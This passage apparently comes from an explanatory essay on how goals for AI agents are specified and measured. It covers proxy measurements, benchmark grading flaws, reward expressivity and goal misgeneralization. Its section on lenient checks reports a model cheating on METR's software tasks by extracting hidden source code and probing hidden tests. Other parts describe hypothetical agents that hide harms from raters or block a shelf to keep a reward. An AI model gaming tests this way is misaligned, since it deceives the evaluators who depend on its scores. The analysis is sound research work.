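2. They value the things themselves and not their own estimates of them. Someone who wants her friends to be happy does not get what she wants if a machine merely convinces her that they are.
3. These things are variables in her model of the world. Some may correspond to nothing real, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.
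4. The agent predicts the world with another model, which may not contain her variables.
5. An agent that is to pursue her goal therefore needs a link between the two models, specifying what in its own model, or in the world, her variables refer to.

Wentworth describes a problem with either choice of model. If the agent adopts the person's model, it also adopts her mistakes and may predict badly, but if it keeps its own model, the quantities she values may not be defined there.

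Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot has two identical mugs from the same factory and wants the robot to shelve the one her grandmother drank from. The robot's features are shape, colour and position, so nothing in its model represents which mug her grandmother used. Someone could add a label for each mug, but if the owner is mistaken and both came from a shop last year, no feature would help, because the mug she means doesn't exist.

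Because of the second step, letting people judge the results does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds in which they notice news reports of mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* describes such an AI as optimising people's estimates of their values. People could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences, and an action may not fit their model of the world. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering.

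The argument is about an idealised person who reasons perfectly and always maximises expected utility. Real people are less consistent, which probably makes the link harder to find. The problem matters more for some goals than for others. For example, the owner and the robot may have very different models of a kitchen and still agree to within a centimetre about where the mug is.

### Whether shared concepts or human labels could supply the link

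That agreement suggests an objection to the fourth step: perhaps any model that predicts the world well ends up with similar concepts. Wentworth grants part of this. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and learning about one tree tells you about others, so even an alien with a radically different model could recognise the pattern. Similarly, a robot needs something like the concept of a solid object with a position to predict what happens when its gripper closes. The objection can even extend to concepts that depend on people, such as "clean enough for guests", since a model needs to represent that too if it is to predict which mugs guests will accept.

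However, a model this good also contains other useful concepts. The robot needs a variable for what the camera shows so that it can predict its camera image, and one for what the owner believes so that it can predict what she will do. The model then contains "the mug is on the shelf", "the image shows a mug on the shelf" and "the owner believes the mug is on the shelf". Convergence makes it likely that the right concept is among them, but somebody still has to select it.

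Human labels are the obvious way to do this. If the owner labels 1,000 genuine photographs of her kitchen, all three concepts fit every label. Suppose she then stages 50 fakes with a printed picture and labels them "no". This rules out the second concept, because the image shows a mug on the shelf in every fake. The third concept still fits all 1,050 labels, and more of her labels can't rule it out, because each one records what she believes. To separate her belief from the facts, someone better informed has to correct a label she got wrong, and then the corrected label fits that person's belief instead.

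In practice, the difference between the measured feature and the intended outcome shrinks as the labeller checks more carefully. An agent can easily fool a labeller who glances at a photograph of a mug, but fooling one who picks up the mug and drinks from it takes about as much work as giving her a mug. Labels therefore work reasonably well for kitchen tasks, but poorly for outcomes that nobody can inspect thoroughly, such as the happiness of people the labeller will never meet.

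The robot could also choose which labels to ask for. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones by the weather, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days. A better system would notice that it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them. The kitchen robot could ask about a picture in front of its lens before the owner thought of staging one. But a question helps only if the possible goals lead to different answers, so asking can't separate what the owner believes from what is true any better than the labels did.

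### A goal stated in a model that the agent replaces

A mismatch between two models can also arise within a single agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers state its goal in terms of its model of the world, or *ontology*, which it later replaces with a better one. Suppose the agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the old goal no longer determines which states are good.

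He proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the original goal. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. To test them, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a move there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict the agent will see. After ten runs from random starting points, the best translation was:

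| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only cell 5 corresponds to the old right end, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect. But if the goal had been cell 3 in the old model, the translation would send the agent to cell 4. This is correct if the programmers meant the cell next to the right end, but one cell too far if they meant the third cell from the left. We can't tell which they meant from the structure of the two models.

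De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only when both models have finitely many states and share the same actions and sensor readings, and it takes too much computation for large models. He rejects the alternative of stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which would avoid the problem because they stay the same when the model changes. The people who build an agent, he argues, care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes.

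A mild form of this choice already arises for robots with learned features. Nair and colleagues keep training their image network while the robot practises, so the numbers stored for a goal may later correspond to a different picture of the kitchen. Encoding the owner's photograph again with the updated network keeps her goal usable. But the photograph defines the goal in terms of sensor readings, so a printed picture in front of the camera can match it.

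### Checking the final state of a database

Software has no camera to tilt. When an agent changes a customer's order, a program can read the order from the database and compare it with what it should be. This kind of *end-state check* is how Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score agents that handle customer service for a shop and an airline. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent follows a written policy and uses a set of functions to read and change the database. The check has two parts:

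1. The final database must be identical to the one correct result for the task.
2. The agent's messages must contain certain pieces of text, if the task requires any.

The agent scores 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do one, she wants whatever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

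The check compares the whole database, so it has no mask, and any unrequested change to the records counts as a failure. This would be too strict if a task had several acceptable results. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's instructions until only one result was possible, for example by specifying a preferred payment method. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguities.

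Here the measurement is the state of the database, which can be correct even when the outcome is not what was intended. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before returning an item. An agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks, so Yao and colleagues caution that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a larger gap. In some of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses never changes the database and passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed about 35%.

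They use cases like this to derive three rules for checks that compare states. The check should accept every state that a successful agent could produce. It should examine irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones. And the correct state should be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it. In τ-bench's tasks with forbidden requests, an agent can pass without changing anything. Requiring the agent to record why it refused would fix this.

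*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) still uses this method. It introduces up to 1,000 tasks in which an agent builds a form for the user to fill in, and it scores the agent on whether the final database exactly matches the target.

### Tests that reject correct work

A repaired computer program is harder to check, because correct repairs can look very different. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from public projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description and the code from before the original repair. A grading program then runs tests that failed before that repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Together, the tests define a set of acceptable programs, which can be too small and exclude correct repairs, or too large and include incorrect ones.

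In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's problems and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests covered things the description didn't ask for. One description concerns a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

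OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions. The details clearly support this for the 49. They also support it for the 26 if a program counts as correct when it does what the description asks. The percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with unfair tests are bound to be common among those. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16%.

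Unfair tests also change what a high score means. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, so an honest programmer who didn't already know about it would have failed. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, and that software engineers marked 249 in a separate review. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the reviews are right, only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, so broken tasks must account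 for at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which may explain some of these passes. Models may also have passed by copying repairs from the projects' stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this.

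### Tests that accept wrong work

Lenient tests appear to be less common in these sets than strict ones, though they are harder to notice because nobody investigates a pass. For 9.4% of all tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers most often named incomplete tests as the main flaw, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct repair.

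They also describe tests that look thorough but check almost nothing. In KernelBench, models write fast programs for graphics chips, and a grader compares each program's output with a correct program's output on random inputs. One common function, relu, returns 0 for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the random inputs all happen to be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. KernelBench also left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where a program could read them instead of doing the calculation.

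Adding tests makes a wrong program less likely to pass but a correct one more likely to fail. Each new test excludes some programs, just as each feature that a goal fixes excludes some states. If each test has a 2% chance of requiring something nobody asked for, about a third of tasks with 20 tests will contain at least one unfair test.

In June 2026, the research organisation METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks showed how much a lenient check can matter. METR reports a *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that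 gave the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions containing added code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

All three estimates come from the same attempts. METR considers none of them robust, and values above 270 hours are far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR concludes from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities are not far beyond its rivals', which fits the lowest estimate best.

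Even that estimate depends on METR recognising the cheating. Solving the task and copying the expected answer can produce the same file, so METR needed evidence of how the model had produced it.

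## What a target state cannot express

A goal that describes only an end state leaves out a good deal, however many features it includes. The owner of the kitchen robot may also care how the mug got to the shelf, what stayed true along the way, which of her wishes takes priority when two conflict, and how fast or certain the robot should be.

### The route

Suppose an open laptop lies between the mug and the shelf. The robot can lift the mug over the laptop in one step or carry it round in three. The owner wants the robot to go round, in case the tea spills. If nothing spills, both routes lead to exactly the same state, so the short route achieves any goal that the long one does, but two steps sooner, no matter how many features are added to the target.

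Rani and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a trace takes several actions to get from one state to another when one action would have been enough, no goal makes that trace optimal, because optimal plans are as short as possible. They also prove that some reward function makes the trace optimal, provided the trace never visits the same state twice.

The proof of this second part sets every reward to 0, which makes every policy optimal, including the one that carries the mug round the laptop. The proof is correct but shows very little, since a policy that pours the tea over the keyboard is also optimal. Such a reward is underspecified by the paper's own definition.

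The designer can write a more useful reward in this case by giving 0 for each action on the wanted route and −1 for any other action. No state on the route occurs twice, so each has one right action, and every departure loses points. (Rani and colleagues only allow rewards that add up points for pairs of a fact and an action, and this format may not always be flexible enough.) But the designer then has to spell out the whole route. Subtracting a point for every step on which the mug is above the laptop is easier, works from any starting position, and lets the robot find its own way round. A goal that specifies only the end state cannot include this penalty.

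### The manner

The owner may also want the robot to move in a certain way. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps while people sleep. Step size can be visible in a single moment, but softness only shows over several, and few people could write a formula for it.

Guan and colleagues therefore train a network to learn such attributes from short clips of behaviour. Engineers rank pairs of clips, for example by which movement is softer, and the network learns to score each clip's softness consistently with these rankings. A second network learns a reward that leads the agent to produce movements with the requested scores, such as −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. The user watches the result and asks for more or less of each attribute until she is satisfied.

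Like the mug's coordinates, the pair (−1.5, 2.0) is a target for features, but these features describe a stretch of behaviour instead of a state. Across four simulated tasks with nine attributes, about 200 labelled clips were enough to learn the attributes, and users then needed about ten rounds of feedback. A standard method that learns from comparisons between clips needed hundreds of answers for each task. However, the clips were synthetic, and softness was available as an attribute only because the engineers had thought of it.

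### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Ordinary rewards have limits too. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. It couldn't require two mugs' handles to match if the robot's description of the state left out the first handle. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give another example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. Their agent moves on a grid and should always go in the same direction, whichever that is.

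Suppose the robot carries a full cup of tea across a tiled floor, and any turn would spill it. The robot may start on any tile, and the state records only its position. If "always right" and "always up" are both optimal from every starting tile, then moving right and moving up are both best actions on every tile. A robot that goes right, then up, then right again takes a best action each time, so its zigzag earns as much reward as a straight line. The reward can't penalise the turn because the position doesn't show which direction the robot came from. If the designer adds the last direction to the state, she can subtract a point for each turn.

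Abel and colleagues prove that for each of three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward captures. The three kinds are sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A ranking of trajectories could express, for example, that the agent should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal within twenty.

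Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result for sets of policies as holding in every finite environment. This is too strong, because in a world with only one state, a policy is a choice of action, and a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set. Still, inexpressible sets seem to be common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, and in nearly all settings some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. Fewer sets could be expressed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

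Some failures matter less than others. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, no reward can make one better than the other. But the agent behaves identically under both, so the owner has no reason to mind.

### Which preferences fit a reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. Preferences fit a Markov reward exactly when they meet five conditions:

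1. *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
4. *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
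5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history has a value, but the reward for a step may still depend on everything that came before it. With the fifth, the value of a history is

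u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first step and h is the rest. This is the usual sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The preference for matching handles violates the fifth condition. Let t be the step that puts the first mug down with its handle to the right, and t′ the same step with the handle to the left. The owner wants the second handle to match the first, so γ(t)(u(right) − u(left)) must be positive and γ(t′)(u(right) − u(left)) must be negative. No values of γ(t) and γ(t′) between 0 and 1 satisfy both requirements. The preference between policies that differ only in an unreached state meets all five conditions but violates a separate assumption, that policies with the same outcomes are equally good.

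Attitudes to risk can also break the fifth condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second 0 or 1. If its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first number. As with the turns on the tiled floor, adding the missing information to the state solves the problem.

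### Conditions that must hold the whole time

If the owner wants the stove to stay off all day, checking the kitchen in the evening isn't enough, because the robot could have switched the stove on at noon and off again at one. Giving a reward of 1 − γ for every step with the stove off, as for a persistent goal, only partly solves this. With γ = 0.99, one lapse on step 100 reduces the robot's discounted return by about 0.004, so the robot will let the lapse happen if it gains a little more than that elsewhere.

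*Linear temporal logic* can express the requirement directly. It adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so the owner can require that the stove is always off, that the mug is eventually on the shelf, or that the mug stays off the shelf until the robot has washed it. The agent maximises the probability that the whole statement is true.

Such a strict goal cannot distinguish rare failures from constant ones. Suppose one robot switches the stove on with a probability of one in a million per step, and another leaves it burning all day. Given unlimited time, the first robot is certain to switch the stove on eventually, so both have a probability of 0 of keeping it off forever. Discounted reward would rate the first robot almost as highly as a perfect one, which most owners would find more sensible.

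*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses such sudden jumps to prove that temporal logic can rank policies in ways that Markov rewards can't. It also proves the reverse. When nothing is random, each policy makes a given statement either true or false, so temporal logic can't rank three policies as best, middling and worst. A robot that takes an hour to shelve the mug then counts either as equal to one that takes a minute or as a complete failure.

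A *reward machine* gives the reward a small memory. It consists of a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. For "wash the mug, then shelve it", the machine starts in the state "unwashed", moves to "washed" once the robot has washed the mug, and gives a reward of 1 if the mug then reaches the shelf. Every Markov reward is a reward machine with a single internal state.

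The robot usually needs to know the machine's internal state too, or it can't tell whether to head for the sink or the shelf. "Has washed the mug" then becomes one more feature, and the owner's wish is an ordinary feature target again. She could treat the laptop the same way, with a feature for whether the mug has ever passed over it. So whether an end state can express a path depends on how much of the past the state records. But the record can get large. If the robot has to wash ten dishes in any order, the machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states to track which are done.

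A *reward-producing program* can compute the reward from the whole history using any rule a programmer can write, for example by counting how often the robot put the mug down on its way. In a table of eleven goal languages, Abel and Ho say such programs can express more than Markov rewards, including conditions over time and goals built from other goals. They describe the programs' computational properties only as "diverse". Markov rewards and temporal logic both support *dynamic programming*, the step-by-step estimation of values on which Q-learning relies, but an arbitrary program might not.

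Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. One covers another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs. A direct ranking of all policies covers every other option by definition, but they suspect that the most expressive options are too hard to optimise in general. Among the less expressive options, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express some ranking that the other two can't. Long-run average reward accounts for the entire unlimited future but ignores anything confined to the beginning, so a glass broken on the first day makes no difference.

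One of the more expressive options combines many reward functions, but it is fully expressive only with a separate function for each combination of state, action and next state. The kitchen with ten yes/no features and six actions would need about 6.3 million functions. Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard it is to train an agent on each option, and they considered only policies that choose actions from the current state. A designer can use their results to rule out an option for a particular goal, but needs other information to choose among the rest.

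### When wishes conflict

A plain target also can't specify which features to give up when the robot can't achieve them all. Suppose the owner wants the mug on the shelf and the baby asleep, but opening the squeaky shelf door would wake the baby. With a sparse reward for achieving both, the robot gets nothing for either alone, so it has no reason to prefer keeping the baby asleep to shelving the mug.

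Weights can express such a preference. Bowling and colleagues consider a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the passengers can decide how many minutes of delay a given reduction in risk is worth, a weighted sum can represent the trade-off. Limits are harder to express this way. Suppose the kitchen robot is allowed to break a glass on at most 1% of its trips. It breaks one on 2% of trips by the fast route and never breaks one on the slow route. The best permitted behaviour is to choose between the routes at random with equal probability.

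No penalty for a broken glass makes taking the fast route on exactly half of the trips the only optimal behaviour. If the penalty is low, the fast route is best on every trip, and if it is high, the slow route is. At the one penalty where the two routes are equally good, the robot is indifferent between all mixtures of them, including taking the fast route every time. The owner's preferences violate the independence axiom, because she rejects the fast route for every trip and accepts the slow one for every trip, but if the robot takes the slow route on half of its trips anyway, she wants it to take the fast one on the other half.

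Someone who would never accept any extra danger, however small, for any gain in speed violates continuity instead. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that break these conditions are unreasonable or show that such rewards are too limited. An owner who sets a 1% limit doesn't seem confused, so at least in this case the rewards look too limited.

### Fast or careful

A target doesn't specify how urgent it is either. In the standard setup, a single discount factor sets the urgency of every goal and also how much risk the robot takes. Suppose rushing gets the mug to the shelf in 20 steps with a 95% chance of success, and moving carefully takes 30 steps with a 99.9% chance. With γ = 0.99, rushing has a value of 0.95 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.78 and moving carefully has a value of 0.74, so rushing is better. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.93 and 0.97, so moving carefully is better. An owner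 who is in no hurry can't express this by changing the target's coordinates. The designer would have to make urgency a separate input and train the robot on different settings.

### The cauldron

Lowering the urgency raises a different worry, about how much effort an agent will put into becoming more certain. Goals that an agent can complete look safer than quantities it has to maximise. An agent that must make as much money as possible is never finished, whereas one that must put a mug on a shelf seems to have nothing more to gain once the mug is there.

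*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) argues that an agent with a seemingly modest goal can keep working even when it has almost certainly achieved it. The paper uses the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's program assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Extra water earns no extra points, but the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and the broom can nearly always raise it a little. Even at 99.9%, the broom keeps fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

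Whether the broom keeps going depends on how much utility it loses by gaining extra certainty. Suppose the probability of success is 0.99, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt but lowers utility by 0.005.

| Checks | Probability of success | Total cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.9899 |

Only the first check is worth making. If checking carried no penalty, every check would raise the expected score, so the broom would never stop. Even a penalty of one millionth per check is enough to stop it after four checks, or after 66 if each check removed only a tenth of the remaining doubt.

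The cap on the score makes it easier to deter flooding with a penalty. Once the probability of success is 0.99, the broom can gain at most 0.01 more, so a penalty of 0.02 for flooding the floor is enough to make flooding for extra certainty not worthwhile. If the broom earned a point for every bucket, a large enough flood would outweigh any fixed penalty. A goal that the agent can complete is therefore safer when the harm is penalized, even if the size of the penalty is a rough estimate.

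The cap doesn't prevent harms that the score leaves out. If flooding the floor carries no penalty, a gain of 0.0001 is enough reason for the agent to do it. A penalty per step doesn't solve this, because it measures only the agent's time. Looking into the cauldron and locking everyone out of the room may each take one step, and the lock might remove more doubt. Soares adds that a system with a limited goal may contain parts that maximise something else, such as how efficiently it uses memory.

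### When the task ends

If the training program ends the episode as soon as the mug reaches the target, the robot can't check afterwards. The problem returns when the robot has to decide for itself whether it has finished. In Rani and colleagues' version of a goal as a reward, for example, the agent takes an exit action and gets its full reward only if the goal is true at that moment. An agent that can't see everything then has a reason to check before exiting, and the calculation in the table applies. After training, the robot may also keep acting once the mug is at the target unless someone adds a rule that stops it.

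A reward for staying at the target discourages the robot from tossing the mug, but it also means that the task never ends. Suppose the robot gets 1 − γ for each step with the mug on the shelf, γ is 0.99, and on each step there is a chance of 0.001 that the owner takes the mug away for good. The value of having the mug there is

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ × 0.999) ≈ 0.91

If the robot first blocks the shelf so that this chance falls to 0.0001, the value rises to 0.99. Blocking the shelf is worth a delay of up to eight steps, although the owner presumably wanted the mug there so that she could take it. A designer could give the reward for only ten steps and end the episode. Ten steps is long enough to discourage the robot from tossing the mug, and the chance that the mug is taken in that time is only about 1%, so the robot has much less to gain from guarding it.

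### Stopping at good enough

People want the broom to "not try too hard", as Soares puts it. One way to make this precise is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best. A broom that only has to be 95% certain has no reason to check anything once it is 99% certain.

Subramani and colleagues prove that no objective that scores each trajectory and averages the scores can express the goal of succeeding with at least a given probability while being indifferent to any higher probability. If success scores higher than failure, a greater chance of success always raises the average. The designer has to apply the threshold to the average itself, for instance by rating a policy 1 if its average score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

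Such an objective also does not rank the plans that exceed its threshold. Carrying ten buckets and flooding the castle may both exceed 95%, so the broom's choice depends on the order in which its program considers them. The same kind of indifference leads to side effects. The objective may also be hard to learn from because it is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a policy that improves from 20% to 80% gets no credit. Abel and Ho list the computational properties of satisficing as unknown.

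### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, who also led the work on environmental goals, proposed another kind of agent, the *quantilizer*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem it addresses with a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the ways people carry out the task. It ranks these behaviours by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

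The random choice limits how likely any unusual plan can be. Suppose one in a million people would flood the castle, and flooding gets the highest score. A maximiser floods it every time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from a tenth of the distribution, which makes each plan in that tenth ten times as likely, so it floods the castle once in 100,000 attempts. With q = 0.001, it does so once in 1,000. A smaller q gives better results on average but is more dangerous. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents q as a setting that people can adjust to the risk they will accept, and describes the approach as purely theoretical so far.

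The limit applies to each choice separately. With q = 0.01, each choice now carries a one in 10,000 risk of a flood, so an agent that makes 10,000 such choices can expect about one flood. The method also excludes excellent plans that people rarely think of, because they are as unlikely as the disasters.

A quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of what people would do, gives little protection against harm that people cause often. Suppose the score rewards speed, and 5% of people would use the fastest method, pushing the mug straight through the glasses on the shelf. With q = 0.1, these people make up half of the fastest tenth, so the robot breaks the glasses on half of its attempts, ten times as often as the people it imitates.

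## Whether a trained agent pursues the target it was given

The problems so far would remain even if training worked perfectly. Training can add another, since a robot with a sensible target, reliable features and a correct reward may still learn to put the mug somewhere else.

### The target, the training measure and the pursued states

"The robot's goal" can mean three things:

- The *target* z is what the owner gives the robot, such as the coordinates of a spot on the shelf.
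- The *training measure* is what the engineer used to score the robot's attempts. Here it is the goal-achievement function R.
- The *pursued states* are those that the robot's behaviour in fact steers towards, from different starting points and around different obstacles.

The reward R can change which states the policy pursues only during training. R is usually not used afterwards, so if the policy then takes mugs to the wrong place, no reward corrects it.

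We can only find out which states the robot pursues by watching it. If somebody moves the mug or blocks the way and the robot still gets the mug to the sink, then it is pursuing the state where the mug is in the sink, whatever z specifies. This describes the robot's behaviour and doesn't require the network to contain anything like a wish for that state.

What the owner wants is separate from all three. When R fails to capture it, the goal is *misspecified*, as in the earlier sections on missing and badly measured features. This section is about a mismatch between R and the states the agent pursues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur at once.

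### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

If the robot moves to a new kitchen and drops the mug or gets stuck in a corner, its abilities have failed to carry over. If it instead carries the mug round every obstacle but sets it down on the wrong shelf, its abilities have carried over but its goal hasn't. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) calls this second failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on.

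Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to succeed. Otherwise they would attribute the failure to a lack of ability.

Goal misgeneralization is possible when two features coincide throughout training. If the requested shelf is always the blue one, putting the mug on the requested shelf and putting it on the blue shelf earn the same reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. They prove that if ambiguous training may return any agent that is optimal in those situations, it may return one that pursues the unintended goal in other situations.

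The proof shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on which goal a network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxy goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or give reward more often.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents pursuing a target other than the one they were given. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

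Since an agent may bump into a coin by accident, they also measured how often it would have touched an invisible one. The agent touched the visible coin slightly more often. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), also found a small advantage of 3.63% over a baseline, but suggests that the agent may simply have been better at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, which supports the idea that it got coins by luck.

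An agent that runs to the end of the level could be moving right or looking for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, so it was moving right. Yet its value function gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's policy and value function had learned different proxies for the coin, so anyone using the values to predict its behavior would have been wrong.

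Small changes to training fixed the problem. The agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

### Monsters that run out

In CoinRun, the experimenters changed the levels, but in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent changed its environment itself. It moved on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when it ran into a monster without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

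One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, which were useless once the monsters were gone. They got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen the grid without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

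The reward was correct throughout, and no agent earned points for a shield. But "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" had led to nearly the same behaviour over 25 steps.

An agent that keeps learning may correct such a mistake, though perhaps too late. In another of their experiments, an agent earned points by felling trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. As it got better at felling, it cleared the forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its felling. When trees could not grow back once all were gone, the forest never recovered.

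Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to produce the effect, so these can't show how common it is.

### How rare the exceptions can be

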